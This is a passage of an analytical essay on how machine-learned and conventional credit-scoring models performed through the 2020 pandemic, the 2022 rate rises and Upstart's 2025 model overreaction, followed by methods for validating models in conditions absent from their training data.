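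Small banks cut back least, which fits the funding explanation. But large banks, which also had deposits, cut their approval rate almost as steeply as the alternative lenders, so caution must have mattered too. A broader survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found no change in banks' approval rates, though it covered the whole first quarter, including two months before the shock.

On balance, a loss of funding explains the collapse in lending on the platform better than caution does. The collapse is weak evidence about how accurate the lenders' models were, because loans that were never made could not default. A lender that lost its funding in March 2020 may even have avoided some bad loans that its model would have approved.

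### Why loan buyers left Upstart in 2022

Upstart's funding shrank two years later, after its 2021 loans had begun to miss their return targets. In his August 2022 statement, Girouard wrote that lenders and investors had paused or reduced their purchases but hadn't cancelled their agreements. He attributed this to "loss aversion", saying the economy was so uncertain that partners gave far more weight to possible losses than to possible gains.

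He gave a fuller account the following February, according to Upstart's transcript (2023). He called 2022 a "perfect storm" for the business, in which the end of stimulus had hit Upstart's borrowers like a recession and the fastest interest rate rises in decades had made lenders and investors nervous. Upstart's lending fell by 14% over the year, and in early 2023 it laid off 365 people, about a fifth of its staff.

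But investors may have stopped buying the loans because they no longer believed the forecasts. By August 2022, an investor who had bought late-2021 loans with a target return of 7.5% a year could expect only about 3.3%, and had little reason to trust the target on the next batch.

Girouard's best evidence against this is that many banks cut back even though the loans they kept were on course to meet or beat their targets. Disappointment with the model's past results can't easily explain the cutbacks. The number of lenders with agreements to use Upstart also rose from 42 to 92 in a year, so lenders weren't giving up on the technology, although Girouard said the new ones were starting cautiously.

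Other parts of Girouard's account fit the sceptical reply better. He wrote that with fewer competitors on the platform, the remaining investors could take conservative positions and still earn higher profits. If the cost of money had been the only problem, higher returns should have kept some buyers interested, but he acknowledged that participation fell anyway. An investor who turns down a high predicted return probably doubts the prediction. The loss aversion Girouard described may have been largely that doubt, since fear that losses will exceed a forecast is hard to tell apart from distrust of it.

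The shortfall in loan returns and the rise in interest rates were both large enough to matter to the investor who bought loans in late 2021. The Federal Reserve's policy rate, a rough guide to what safe short-term investments pay, was close to zero at the time, so the target return was more than 7 points higher. By the end of 2022 the policy rate had risen by 4.25 points. If the loans had earned their target, they would still have beaten safe investments by about 3 points. With the return Upstart expected in August, they would have done about 1 point worse.

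Higher interest rates account for half of that deterioration and the missed forecast for the other half. Upstart could charge more for new loans, unlike existing ones, but only up to its interest-rate ceiling. It would probably have lent less in 2022 even with perfect forecasts, though it would have had a much better record to show nervous buyers.

Upstart responded by seeking investors who would commit money for longer periods and preparing to hold more loans itself in the meantime. Girouard presented this as a sign of confidence in the model. Committed funding protects a lender when buyers panic, but it also keeps buyers from leaving when the forecasts are wrong.

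### Chinese online lenders and a state bank in 2020

*Shadow Banking in a Crisis* (Bao and Huang, 2021) compared loans in China from three leading online lenders with loans from one state-owned commercial bank between July 2019 and June 2020. The bank and the online lenders all increased their lending after the outbreak in January 2020, and the online lenders increased theirs more.

Before the outbreak, between 2% and 5% of borrowers were delinquent at both the bank and the online lenders, with no statistically significant difference between the two in any month. Five months after the outbreak, the delinquency rate was still 4% at the bank but had passed 20% at the online lenders. Rapid lending growth would normally have held the rate down for a while, because new borrowers have had little time to fall behind.

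The economy alone can't explain a gap that large, because both groups were lending in the same country during the same months. But the online lenders had also taken on more borrowers who were new, had low incomes or lived in places with high infection rates, while the bank's extra lending went mostly to existing customers. Bao and Huang found that neither first-time borrowers nor the local severity of the outbreak fully explained the difference in delinquency.

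The most useful comparison is between bank and online loans owed by the same person. Borrowers who had both tended to pay the bank first. Suppose someone owes ¥1,000 a month to each lender, loses half their income and can afford only one payment. Both lenders have the same job, savings and credit record on file, but the person defaults only on the online loan. A bank that used the same model as the online lender would therefore have seen fewer defaults.

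Some of the evidence does suggest model error. Before the outbreak, a loan's interest rate predicted well whether the borrower would fall behind, for both kinds of lender. Afterwards, it no longer predicted delinquency on the online loans. If the online lenders set higher rates for people they considered riskier, their ranking of borrowers no longer matched who fell behind.

It is unclear how far machine learning was to blame. The comparison includes only one bank, and the lenders differed in their methods, their customers and how willing borrowers were to repay them. If the online lenders had used a scorecard, they would still have had the same new customers, and borrowers would still have given their loans low priority for repayment.

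### Scoring the same loans in two ways

An earlier shock in China allows a more direct comparison of methods. On 17 November 2017, China's central bank issued draft rules that cut off an important source of funding for online lenders and capped the interest rates that some of them could charge. Lenders stopped renewing credit to risky borrowers, and many sole traders who had depended on renewal defaulted.

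Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?*, studied about 344,000 personal loans that one online lender made between May and September of that year. All the loans predated the shock, so the lender couldn't have changed its approvals in response. The default rate rose about 3 percentage points by the end of December and took about a year to return to its earlier level.

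The lender built its own score by training decision trees on 20 facts about each borrower. Gambacorta and colleagues compared this score with two logistic regressions. One used 13 facts that banks typically have, mostly from credit card records. The other added the remaining seven, which included phone use and online shopping. The table shows how well each method ranked borrowers over the whole period.

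| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, bank data only | 0.594 |
| Logistic regression, all 20 facts | 0.607 |
| Lender's learned score | 0.639 |

After the shock, all three methods became worse at ranking borrowers, but the learned score worsened less than the regressions. Before November it had been statistically no better than the regression with all 20 facts, and afterwards it was clearly better. Gambacorta and colleagues suggest that the learned score could pick up combinations of facts that matter more under stress, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

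The researchers tested the regressions on the same loans they had fitted them to, which makes the regressions look more accurate than they are, but the lender's learned score had the advantage of more training data. As a check, the researchers refitted the regressions on 10,000 customers from 2015 and 2016, before any of the tested loans existed. In this test, the learned score was ahead even before the shock, and its lead still widened afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that some of that lead may come from the experience of the staff who built the score rather than from the technique.

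The study is evidence against the idea that machine-learned models are less robust than simple ones. But it measures only ranking, not calibration, and the shock was much milder than the pandemic and worked mainly through the supply of credit. Gambacorta and colleagues published a version of the research in the *Journal of Financial Stability* in 2024.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fintech Credit Risk Assessment for SMEs*, reached a similar conclusion using 1.8 million small-business loans from MYbank, a Chinese online bank. They report that machine learning predicted defaults better than a conventional scorecard, both in normal times and when a large policy shock hit. They also found that a scorecard that used MYbank's sales and payments data did reasonably well, so some of the advantage came from the data.

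This confirmation is not fully independent, because two of the researchers worked on both studies and another ran a research institute at Ant Group, MYbank's parent company. Huang and colleagues state that Ant had no influence on their analysis.

### Loans from 2021 and 2022 at other lenders

Comparing losses on Upstart's 2021 and 2022 vintages with those of other lenders should help separate Upstart's errors from the state of the economy. If losses at lenders with simple scorecards also doubled, most of the increase probably had nothing to do with machine learning. KBRA, a rating agency that tracks Upstart's trusts, publishes an index of securitised loans from US online lenders that could serve as a benchmark.

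Losses have to be compared with each lender's own forecast, because raw losses mostly reflect whom the lender serves. Suppose one lender expects to lose 15% of a vintage and loses 25%, while another expects 3% and loses 5%. The first lender's loss rate is five times the second's, but both underestimated their losses by the same proportion. An index of online lenders also can't test machine learning unless some of them use simpler methods, and lenders rarely disclose enough to show whether any do.

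FICO's figures for the whole market give a rough idea of how a simple method would have done. A lender might have judged people only by their FICO scores and expected the next few years to resemble the year from April 2020. It would then have predicted that 2.8% of personal-loan accounts with scores of 650 to 699 would become at least 90 days late within a year. In the year from April 2023, 6.7% did, which is 3.9 percentage points higher. A more cautious prediction based on the figures for 2008 would still have been 2.7 points too low.

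Upstart's worst vintage, from late 2021, missed its target return by 4.2 percentage points a year. The two errors aren't strictly comparable, because a late loan doesn't always end in a loss, the dates differ, and Upstart had many riskier borrowers. Still, a lender using only a credit score could easily have made an error of similar size.

The same figures also suggest that the economy wasn't the only cause. Credit card accounts became seriously late about as often in the year from April 2023 as in 2008, but the rate for personal loans was two thirds higher than in 2008. Inflation and rising interest rates affected people with both kinds of debt, so something about personal loans must have changed as well. Looser approvals by online lenders are a plausible cause, though the score bands differ and the personal-loan market had changed a great deal since 2008.

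### Banks' loss reserves in 2020

Conventional models also had a large failure in 2020, in the opposite direction. Banks set aside reserves for losses they expect on existing loans, and an accounting rule that most large US banks adopted that year requires the reserves to cover expected losses over a loan's whole life. Banks typically estimate these losses with regressions that link past losses to unemployment, house prices and similar figures, then feed in an economic forecast.

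Suppose such a regression, fitted to data from the 2008 crisis, adds 0.4 points to a bank's annual loss rate for each extra percentage point of unemployment. When US unemployment jumped by about 11 points in spring 2020, it would have added 4.4 points. Instead, the charge-off rate on consumer loans more than halved by the end of 2021. Large banks added heavily to their reserves in the first half of 2020 and released much of the money the following year, when the losses hadn't come.

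Part of this overshoot came from the economic forecasts, because unemployment fell faster than most economists had expected. But the regressions would have been badly wrong even with perfect unemployment forecasts, because stimulus and payment pauses suspended the relationship they were fitted to. The same kind of concept drift affected machine-learned models.

Many banks limited the damage with overlays, manual adjustments that staff make when they think a model is missing something. In 2020 staff could lower the estimated losses to allow for government support. Later they could keep reserves above the model's figure, in case relief had only postponed defaults. Overlays depend on staff judgement, and banks still reserved more than they needed.

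Reserving too much was also a fairly cheap mistake for banks to correct, because the excess lowers a bank's profits only until the bank releases it. A lender that underestimates defaults when it sets interest rates can't raise the rate on a fixed-rate loan afterwards. The smaller public outcry over banks' reserves is therefore poor evidence that the banks' models were more accurate than Upstart's.

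### Whether learned models did worse

The evidence on ranking slightly favours learned models. The Chinese lender's score held up better than regressions on the same loans, and LendingClub's grades kept their lead over FICO scores in the pandemic. The main exception is the random forest in Kiefer and Mayock's mortgage study, which was at a disadvantage in that test.

There is no sign that either simple or machine-learned models stayed well calibrated. When Shoeibi and colleagues tested three models on later LendingClub loans, the logistic regression was about as miscalibrated as the two learned models. This is the fairest direct comparison, though it comes from a calm period. The reserve models of 2020 were simple, and they got the direction of the change wrong.

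How lenders used the models probably mattered more than the mathematics. By the end of 2022, Upstart was making 82% of its personal loans with no human involvement. Automation lets a lender grow quickly, as Upstart did in 2021, but it also removes the person who might notice that an applicant's bank balance came from a stimulus cheque. A lender that automated a scorecard in the same way would run the same risk.

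A better test would be to fit a scorecard and a learned model to the same pre-2021 loans, use each to predict the default rate of everyone who borrowed through Upstart in 2021, and compare those predictions with the actual rate. Upstart has the records to do this.

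## Models that adjust to the economy, and one that overreacted in 2025

After its 2021 and 2022 loans missed their targets, Upstart changed how its model accounts for the economy. It now splits the risk of default into a part that depends on the applicant and a factor for current economic conditions, which Upstart re-estimates as payments come in. A lender that does this can correct its default probabilities within weeks, but an error in the estimate of the economy affects the predicted risk of every new loan.

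Adjusting credit models for the economy is an older idea than machine learning. The reserve models that banks used in 2020 relied on economic forecasts, whereas Upstart estimates conditions from its own borrowers' recent payments. Stimulus cheques that kept people paying during mass unemployment would therefore lower Upstart's estimate of risk. Other consumer lenders rarely publish how they adjust for the economy, so it is hard to tell how common this approach is.

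### The Upstart Macro Index

Upstart publishes a simplified version of its estimate, the Upstart Macro Index. A value of 1.25 means that economic conditions have raised defaults 25% above the long-run average for the same borrowers, and 0.75 means defaults are 25% below it. In February 2023 Upstart described the index as one of the previous year's improvements and planned to publish it monthly so that lenders could adjust their own programmes.

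According to Upstart (2026), the underlying model predicts for each month of a loan whether the borrower will be up to date, late or in default, and how likely the borrower is to move from one state to another. It can therefore learn from borrowers who have just fallen behind, three to five months before they would count as defaults. The model also uses the calendar month as a variable, alongside thousands of facts about the borrower and the loan, so Upstart can score the same loans as if they were running in different months. If the predicted default rate for a group of borrowers is 9% under the latest conditions and 6% under average ones, the index is 9 ÷ 6, or 1.5.

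This method's weakness is that the calendar month picks up any change over time that the other variables miss. Suppose a competitor starts to attract Upstart's safest applicants, in a way that doesn't show in their files. The remaining borrowers default more often than their files suggest, and the model may attribute the difference to the economy. Upstart says that thousands of variables are enough to control for such changes. It also reports that the index is highly correlated with the savings rate, inflation and interest rates. That is fairly weak support, because all three swung sharply in the early 2020s, as did many other things that could affect defaults.

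The cause of the extra risk may not matter much for setting interest rates, as long as the risk persists. It matters more to an investor judging the model, because a rising index implies that the economy caused the higher losses.

Economic conditions also affect some borrowers more than others. In November 2025 Datta, then the chief financial officer, put the index at about 1.2 or 1.3 for subprime borrowers and considerably higher for people with credit scores in the low to mid 700s. The index compares each group with its own default rate before the pandemic, so subprime borrowers were still the riskier group despite their lower index. A lender that applied an index of 1.45 to a group whose own figure was 1.25 would overstate that group's defaults by 16%. Upstart's underwriting uses more detailed estimates than the single published number. Some of the increase in defaults among borrowers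 in the 700s may also come from credit scores that pandemic relief had inflated.

### From about 0.8 in 2021 to 1.53 in 2026

According to Upstart's *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), the index averaged around 0.8 in 2021 and was in the 1.4s for most of 2025. By that estimate, an identical loan was 43% less likely to default in 2021 than in most of 2025. The index was presumably also well below 1.0 in 2020, when Upstart's defaults ran about 50% below its expectations. When it published the August 2026 reading, Upstart (2026) noted that the index had stayed above 1.0 since early 2022 and peaked at 1.68 in 2024.

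| Period or date of reading | Index |
|---|---|
| 2021, average | about 0.8 |
| 2024, peak | 1.68 |
| Much of 2025 | 1.4–1.5 |
| October 2025 to January 2026 | 1.35–1.45 |
| February 2026 | 1.35 |
| May 2026 | 1.49 |
| 3 August 2026 | 1.50 |
| 5 October 2026 | 1.49 |
| 3 November 2026 | 1.53 |

Upstart chose the index's baseline of 1.0 to represent its view of the long-run average. The index has been above 1.0 for more than four years, so that view looks optimistic. Some of what Upstart attributes to a bad economy may be a lasting change in how often these borrowers default.

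Even an accurate index wouldn't have kept lenders from underestimating defaults on 2021 loans. A lender that adjusted to it that year would have cut its default estimates by 20% shortly before defaults rose. If the index then went from 0.8 to 1.4 and stayed there, borrowers would default 75% more often than the lender had predicted. Upstart acknowledges that defaults typically exceed its expectations when the index rises significantly after it makes a loan. Pricing a five-year loan on today's index assumes that conditions will stay about the same. A fast index can still limit how many more loans the lender misprices after conditions change.

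Upstart used to publish each month's figure about four weeks after the month ended. Upstart (2026) released the May 2026 figure on 25 June, for instance, and revised April's from 1.46 to 1.43. An earlier release (Upstart, 2026) had lowered March's from 1.42 to 1.37. Changes in method can also alter past figures. In February 2026, Upstart (2026) began dating certain partial losses from when the borrower first fell behind, and applied the change to all earlier loans.

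Since July 2026, Upstart (2026) has named each reading after its publication date and revised it only to fix an error or reflect a major upgrade. The 8 July reading used payments through 2 July, though even data this recent can miss borrowers in trouble, who often keep paying for a while. Ending routine revisions gives outsiders a record of roughly what Upstart assumed at the time, but it doesn't make the first estimate more accurate.

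### A fast estimate is noisy and a smooth one is late

Suppose a small lender estimates its own index by counting borrowers who miss a payment for the first time. The true index is 1.40, and at that level about 400 borrowers a month do so. By chance alone, the monthly count typically varies by about 20 (the square root of 400), which is 5%, or 0.07 on the index. Averaging several months reduces this error but makes the estimate slower to reflect a real change. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the true index jumps to 1.60, with the chance variation left out.

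| Months averaged | Typical error | Chance of reading 1.50 or more when the truth is 1.40 | Reading one month after the jump | Reading three months after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 8% | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.04 | under 1% | 1.47 | 1.60 |
| 6 | 0.03 | almost zero | 1.43 | 1.50 |

A lender that relies on one month of payments will see a false rise of at least 0.1 about once a year and will turn people away needlessly. Averaging six months of payments almost eliminates that mistake, but three months after a real deterioration the average will reflect only half of it, and the lender will have underpriced every loan in the meantime.

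### Upstart tightens its lending in the third quarter of 2025

Upstart launched Model 22, a new version of its personal-loan model, in May 2025. The index rose in July and August. Girouard called the increase modest, and Datta put it at almost 0.2 points over the quarter before it subsided. From a starting point of 1.4, a rise of 0.2 means 14% more predicted defaults among the same borrowers.

In the simple pricing example used earlier, with a 3% funding cost, a lender has to charge 16.3% instead of 14.4% when a borrower's default probability rises from 10% to 11.4%. For a riskier borrower whose probability rises from 22% to 25.1%, the rate goes from 32.1% to 37.6%. That exceeds Upstart's ceiling of 35.99%, so the model would reject this borrower. Girouard described the same pattern on the November earnings call, with higher rates for safer borrowers and rejections among riskier ones. According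 to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), the model also approved somewhat smaller loans.

Upstart's conversion rate from enquiries to loans fell from 23.9% in the second quarter to 20.6% in the third. Enquiries rose by over 30%, to more than two million, so Upstart still made about 428,000 loans, 15% more than in the second quarter. At the second-quarter conversion rate, it would have made roughly 69,000 more.

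The economic adjustment doesn't explain all of the gap. Upstart began counting home-loan enquiries that quarter, and including them in the earlier rate would have lowered it by up to half a percentage point (Upstart, 2025). Borrowers were also repaying early more often, which reduces the interest a lender earns, so the model raised interest rates on new loans to compensate. Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, acknowledged that Upstart's marketing had reached people who were a little less likely to get a loan. Girouard nevertheless called the model's caution "pretty much the dominant driver", and most of the drop seems to come from it.

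Fee revenue was about 6% below Upstart's internal expectations. Upstart reported $2.9 billion of lending, below the $3.3 billion analysts had expected. Its shares fell 14.8% after the results, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025).

### "Exactly as designed" and "overreacting"

In the press release of 4 November, Girouard described the platform as "performing exactly as designed". On the call the same day, he told an analyst that the model had moved quickly and was "maybe overreacting". Both statements can be true if the design was too sensitive, as Gu's explanation suggested. Gu attributed the tightening partly to outside volatility and partly to the model's design and sampling variance. He said Upstart had built the model to respond faster than any competitor's, and one side effect was that it could respond too strongly.

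Gu didn't say how much each of these causes contributed to the rise, but by a rough calculation, sampling error could explain only a small part of it. Upstart had about 105,000 repayments due each day, or more than three million a month. If 2% of those were first missed payments, there would be about 63,000 a month, and chance would typically move the overall index by less than 0.01, compared with the actual rise of almost 0.2.

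Chance matters much more in small groups. For a group with one hundredth of the borrowers, the typical error would be ten times as large, around 0.06, so when a model estimates many such groups, one will often seem to be in trouble by chance. Gu told one analyst that the model had picked up raised risk "in various pockets of borrowers", but he told another that he didn't think a problem in one particular segment explained what happened that quarter. If the rise was broad, either something real happened to Upstart's borrowers or the estimate was poorly designed.

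Analysts doubted there had been a real deterioration because other lenders weren't reporting one. One said on the call that nearly every lender his team covered that quarter had good volumes and positive credit trends, and asked which population or region the model had reacted to, but Gu didn't name any. John Hecht of the investment bank Jefferies wrote in a note that the explanation was confusing and contrasted with the overall market. David Scharf of Citizens thought such misreads were a reason to question how different Upstart's model really was from those of other machine-learning lenders.

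Gu replied that other lenders judge their credit by charge-offs on older loans, and that Upstart could detect a change three to six months before such measures did. If so, a broad deterioration in the summer should have appeared in other lenders' figures by early 2026. But by then the Federal Reserve's delinquency rate for consumer loans was slightly below its 2025 average. A real but brief rise among Upstart's customers might not have shown up in such a broad measure. Even so, Upstart itself saw no material deterioration in consumer credit, and Gu conceded that with hindsight one could call the episode "a bit of a false negative", meaning that the model had wrongly counted against good borrowers.

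### The case for preferring overreaction

Girouard argued that a model that overreacts is better than one that underreacts, "because it did revert". That is a weak reason, since a model that underreacts also catches up eventually. A better reason is the difference in cost between the two errors.

On a $10,000 one-year loan with a 10% default probability and the usual 3% funding cost, a lender that estimates the probability at 8% charges 12% interest and loses about $224 on average. If it estimates 12%, it charges 17% and gains about $234 on average, or nothing if the borrower goes elsewhere. Investors should therefore prefer a lender that tends to overestimate default risk, especially after 2021. They should do so only up to a point, because the borrowers most likely to refuse an inflated rate are those with better offers, who tend to be safer.

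Upstart earns most of its revenue from fees on new loans, so its shareholders lose when the model is too cautious and turns good applicants away. Borrowers lose too, because someone who took out a fixed-rate loan in August 2025 keeps the higher rate after the index has fallen, unless they refinance.

Another drawback of caution is that a lender has no repayment records for the applicants it rejects. Upstart partly addressed this in the fourth quarter of 2025 by launching a model called M25, whose training data included people who had applied to Upstart but borrowed elsewhere. Their repayments give Upstart some idea of which applicants it was wrong to reject, although the outside loans may have had different rates and sizes.

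### The April 2026 lawsuit

In April 2026 a shareholder sued Upstart over Model 22, alleging that the model had been too cautious and that the company had misled investors about it. A model can be too cautious without fraud, so the case depends on what executives knew when they spoke to investors. The complaint draws on Gu's remark on the November call that "we were knowingly making a choice with our model" to be more conservative earlier in the quarter.

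That could mean managers decided to tighten lending and kept quiet about it. It could also mean they saw the model tighten and let it, which fits Girouard's statement on the same call that "we don't overrule the model". Either way, managers could have known that lending had tightened without knowing that the model was wrong, and Upstart's executives still described the response as broadly correct when they reported it.

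The allegations remain unproven.

### The planned fix and the results through late 2026

Gu said Upstart had found ways to cut the measurement error in its economic estimate by about half. He expected this to remove about half of the unwanted month-to-month swings in conversion that came from recalibrating the model. Girouard expected the model to become a little less responsive.

Upstart didn't disclose the techniques. Halving the error by collecting more payments alone would take about four times as many payments. Another common approach is to pull each small group's estimate towards the average for everyone, which removes much of the noise but makes the model react more slowly when only one group is in trouble. Gu had said the model should quickly detect problems among groups such as federal employees and service workers, so if Upstart took this approach, it gave up some of the speed it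 had advertised.

Lending recovered after the episode, with the number of loans rising 6% in the fourth quarter of 2025. Fee revenue slightly exceeded the company's guidance, which Datta credited to new underwriting models. A better test came the following spring, when the index rose from 1.35 in February to 1.49 in May, nearly as much as it had the summer before. Second-quarter lending was still 50% higher than a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Loan Originations Jump 50% as It Preps Bank Launch* (2026). This is encouraging but doesn't establish that the fix worked, because Upstart's car and home loans had been growing several times faster than its personal loans. Total lending could rise even if the model was turning away more personal-loan applicants.

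Lending weakened in the autumn, from an average of $53.1 million per funding day in September 2026, according to FinancialContent's *Why Is Upstart (UPST) Stock Soaring Today* (2026), to $48.1 million in October, according to Upstart (2026). That was a fall of about 9%, while the index rose from 1.49 to 1.53. Upstart also cut its revenue forecast for the year from $1.4 billion to $1.35 billion, and Gu, by then chief executive, blamed economic conditions, according to FinancialContent's *Upstart (NASDAQ:UPST) posts better-than-expected sales in Q3 2026, stock soars* (2026). The model may again have reacted strongly to a small change. But the Federal Reserve had just raised interest rates and bond yields had climbed, which makes loans more expensive to fund whatever the model does.

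As of June 2026, Upstart expected some vintages to miss their return targets, but not the one from the third quarter of 2025, which includes the loans made during the episode. This could mean that the model assessed the economy correctly that summer, or that it set interest rates too high, since higher interest makes a return target easier to meet.

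## Validating a model for conditions absent from its training data

A lender that re-estimates the state of the economy from recent payments can correct its model only after conditions have changed. Before then, it can test the model only on past loans. Lenders usually train the model on most of these loans, then compare the model's predictions for the rest with what those borrowers did.

The case against relying on such a test is short:

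1. A test on held-out loans shows how accurate a model is for similar borrowers in similar conditions.
2. A lockdown or a sudden rise in interest rates creates conditions unlike those in the held-out loans.
3. So the test by itself gives no reason to trust the model in the new conditions.

If 10% of 10,000 held-out loans default, the true rate for loans of that kind is very probably between 9.4% and 10.6%. With a million loans, the range narrows to between 9.94% and 10.06%. However large the sample, these ranges do not apply to people who have just lost their jobs and received a stimulus cheque if the sample includes no such borrowers.

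A model may still work in conditions absent from its training data. LendingClub's grades kept ranking borrowers in the right order through the pandemic, but nobody could have known from a held-out test in 2019 that they would.

In a July 2021 letter to US regulators about AI in banking, Upstart (2021) used an example from earthquake forecasting to explain overfitting, where a model follows chance patterns in its data. Before the Fukushima nuclear disaster, forecasters had fitted two connected lines to the relationship between the size of earthquakes and how often they occur. A single straight line would have implied a higher risk. The example also shows that two models can both fit the records and still give different predictions for events that rarely appear in them.

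### What might carry over to a new economy

Some relationships may hold in every economy. People with little spare cash default more often than people with plenty, in both booms and recessions. If a model relies mainly on relationships like that, a lender can learn something about how it will perform in a crisis by testing it in ordinary times. The evidence on how well models rank borrowers by risk partly supports this.

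It is hard to know beforehand which relationships will stay stable. In 2019 the link between unemployment and default looked about as reliable as any, but it broke in 2020, when the government replaced much of the income people lost with their jobs. A lender that understood that unemployment normally leads to default through lost income could have worked out what might break the link. It couldn't have learned this from test results, because lost jobs and lost income went together in most of the old data.

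Past crises might also stand in for future ones. But a lender with ten million loans may have only one or two crises in its records, and for this purpose the number of crises matters more than the number of loans. If a model has been through $n$ past crises and the next one comes from the same mix, each of the $n+1$ is equally likely to be the hardest on the model. The chance that the next is worse than anything in the records is therefore

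$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With two past crises, that probability is one in three, and reducing it to 5% would take 19 crises. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the next crisis will be of a familiar type, which the pandemic was not.

A lender can also consider how much it would lose if the model were wrong. If it lends $10 million of its own money, it can't lose much more than that, whatever the economy does. Knowing this limit can justify using the model, though it doesn't refute the argument, because the model's accuracy in new conditions is as uncertain as before. Unlike the other two replies, this one doesn't require the future to resemble the past.

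### Tests on old loans

Testing a model on randomly chosen loans would have given lenders no warning in 2020 or 2022, because the held-out loans came from the same years as the training loans. Such a test can also overstate a model's accuracy. Qian and colleagues point out that most credit-scoring research mixes loans from different years before splitting them, so a model can learn from later loans when predicting earlier ones. A model with hundreds of variables can often infer roughly when someone applied, for instance from the interest rates on their other debts. If it trains on half of the loans from 2021, it can learn that people who borrowed that year rarely defaulted, and it will do well on the other half, but a lender deciding on applications in January 2021 did not yet have those loans to train on.

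For a long time, researchers using the main public credit-scoring datasets couldn't test a model in chronological order because, according to Qian and colleagues, the data didn't include loan dates. LendingClub's data include dates, which helps explain why so many studies use them. However, they don't cover a full credit crisis at any substantial scale, so most published tests through a crisis concern mortgages.

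Upstart told the regulators that it used cross-validation, a more thorough version of the held-out test. The lender divides its loans into several parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the remaining part, and repeats this until it has used every part as the test. Upstart conceded that a frequently updated model might get only limited testing before the next update, but wrote that validation on past data meant this limitation "can be fully addressed".

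Although past data can make up for a small sample, they can't show how the updated model will perform in an economy they don't cover. Upstart's letter was dated 1 July 2021, and the loans made in the quarter that began that day fell far short of their target return.

The letter also credited much of Upstart's success in the pandemic to how quickly its model took in unemployment data and economic forecasts. Upstart reported that missed and paused payments had risen only half as much among its borrowers as in the industry. But nearly all the loans in trouble at the peak of the pandemic had been made before it, when the model had no alarming unemployment figures to take in. The comparison may show that Upstart had chosen its borrowers well, but it is weak evidence that the model adapted.

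An out-of-time test is fairer than a random one because the lender trains the model on older loans and tests it on newer ones. It can catch gradual change, as it did with the calibration of Shoeibi and colleagues' LendingClub models. But a lender that ran such a test in 2019 would have both trained and tested the model on calm years. In 2021 the test could have done harm, because a model refitted on loans from 2020 and tested on loans from early 2021 would have looked excellent just before defaults rose.

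The test is more informative when a lender repeats it over many pairs of years, as Kiefer and Mayock did with mortgages. Their forecasts were sometimes about 40% too low and sometimes about 40% too high. A lender can use a spread like that to set a margin for error. If the model predicts a 10% default rate, and past tests suggest that actual defaults could be 40% higher, the lender could set interest rates as if 14% of loans will default. With a funding cost of 3% and no recoveries, that raises the break-even interest rate from 14.4% to 19.8%. The higher rate would have covered a good part of the losses on loans from 2021, but it would also have sent many borrowers to a competitor that didn't charge the margin.

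A lender can test directly how a model performs in a crisis by training it only on loans from before the crisis and measuring its accuracy during it. Kündig and Sigrist's study of Freddie Mac mortgages is the best example, because it covers both 2008 and 2020. Ranking accuracy held up in 2008 but fell in 2020, so researchers with data only through 2019 could reasonably have concluded that it survives a crisis.

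Testing a model's calibration through 2008 would have wrongly suggested a surge in defaults in 2020. The test would have been a better guide to 2022 because it shows how far defaults can exceed a forecast, although a lender waiting for unemployment to rise first would have had no warning. Many online lenders couldn't have run the test. Upstart, for example, made its first loans in 2014, and a lender can't easily find out what its newer kinds of data, such as phone use or online shopping, would have shown about borrowers in 2007.

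### Imagined crises and robust models

If no past crisis is a suitable test, a lender can test the model on a hypothetical one, called a stress scenario. Staff choose values for unemployment, interest rates or borrowers' incomes that are absent from the model's training data, and see what it predicts.

A model's prediction for conditions absent from its training data may depend more on the model's mathematical form than on how borrowers behave. Boosted trees split cases at thresholds, so if unemployment never exceeded 10% in the training data, the highest threshold might be 9%. The trees would then make the same prediction at 15% unemployment as at 10%. A logistic regression continues its linear trend in the log-odds. If each extra point of unemployment adds 0.1 to the log-odds, and the default probability is 10% when unemployment is 10%, the regression predicts 15.5% when unemployment is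 15%. Defaults fell in 2020, so the trees would have been closer to the truth, but only by accident.

A useful scenario for the 2022 rate shock would have been easier to write than one for the pandemic, because lenders don't need new data on defaults to work out how higher funding costs affect break-even interest rates. In 2021 any lender could have calculated how many of its applicants would have break-even rates above its interest-rate ceiling if its cost of funds rose from 3% to 8%.

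A lender could also have cut every applicant's income by 8%, to mimic inflation, and scored them again. This test is less reliable because the model learned the effect of income by comparing people with different incomes. Someone whose $50,000 suddenly buys less still has the rent and car payments of a person on $50,000, and may be more likely to miss payments than someone who has always lived on $46,000.

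Even a perfect scenario leaves some error in a model's predictions. Rajan and colleagues gave their subprime mortgage model the actual later path of house prices, and it still predicted too few defaults. Lenders also have to come up with the scenario themselves. After a decade of inflation near 2%, a proposal to test for 9% would have seemed far-fetched at most banks. A scenario with 15% unemployment but no stimulus would have led a lender to turn away nearly everyone in 2020, although most applicants would have repaid.

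Robust training tries to build the protection into the model. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all loans, so the years with the most lending dominate. A lender that wants a model to work in every period can minimise the error in the worst one instead:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{t}\;L_t(\theta)$$

$\theta$ is the vector of the model's weights, and $L_t(\theta)$ is the model's average error on loans from period $t$. Because the error is averaged within each period, a small number of loans from a crisis can matter as much as millions from a boom.

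But the maximum covers only periods in the data, so if the worst of these is 2008, the model gains protection against another 2008. Looking for stable relationships can also lead a developer to drop a variable that matters in a downturn. In Kiefer and Mayock's mortgage data, borrowing nearly the whole value of a home was associated with a much larger increase in risk for 2007 loans than for 2016 loans. Without that variable, the model would miss the borrowers who did worst when house prices fell. Building change over time into the model can also make its predictions worse, as it did for two of Kündig and Sigrist's models once their training data included 2020.

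Qian and colleagues propose testing a credit model on the old loans that most resemble new ones. Like Polo and colleagues, they train boosted trees to tell old records from new ones. The trees give each old loan a probability of being new, and the researchers test the credit model only on the old loans with the highest probabilities. They use the rest for training. They report that this worked better on LendingClub loans than the usual ways of splitting the data.

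This method is a sensible way to deal with a change in the mix of applicants, but it needs applications from the new economy, so a lender can't use it before the economy changes. It also wouldn't have dealt with stimulus payments in 2020, because the old applicants who most resembled someone with $2,000 in the bank had mostly saved the money themselves. In 2022, the same facts on an application came to imply more risk, which the trees can't detect because they never use repayment outcomes.

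### Limiting the cost of an error

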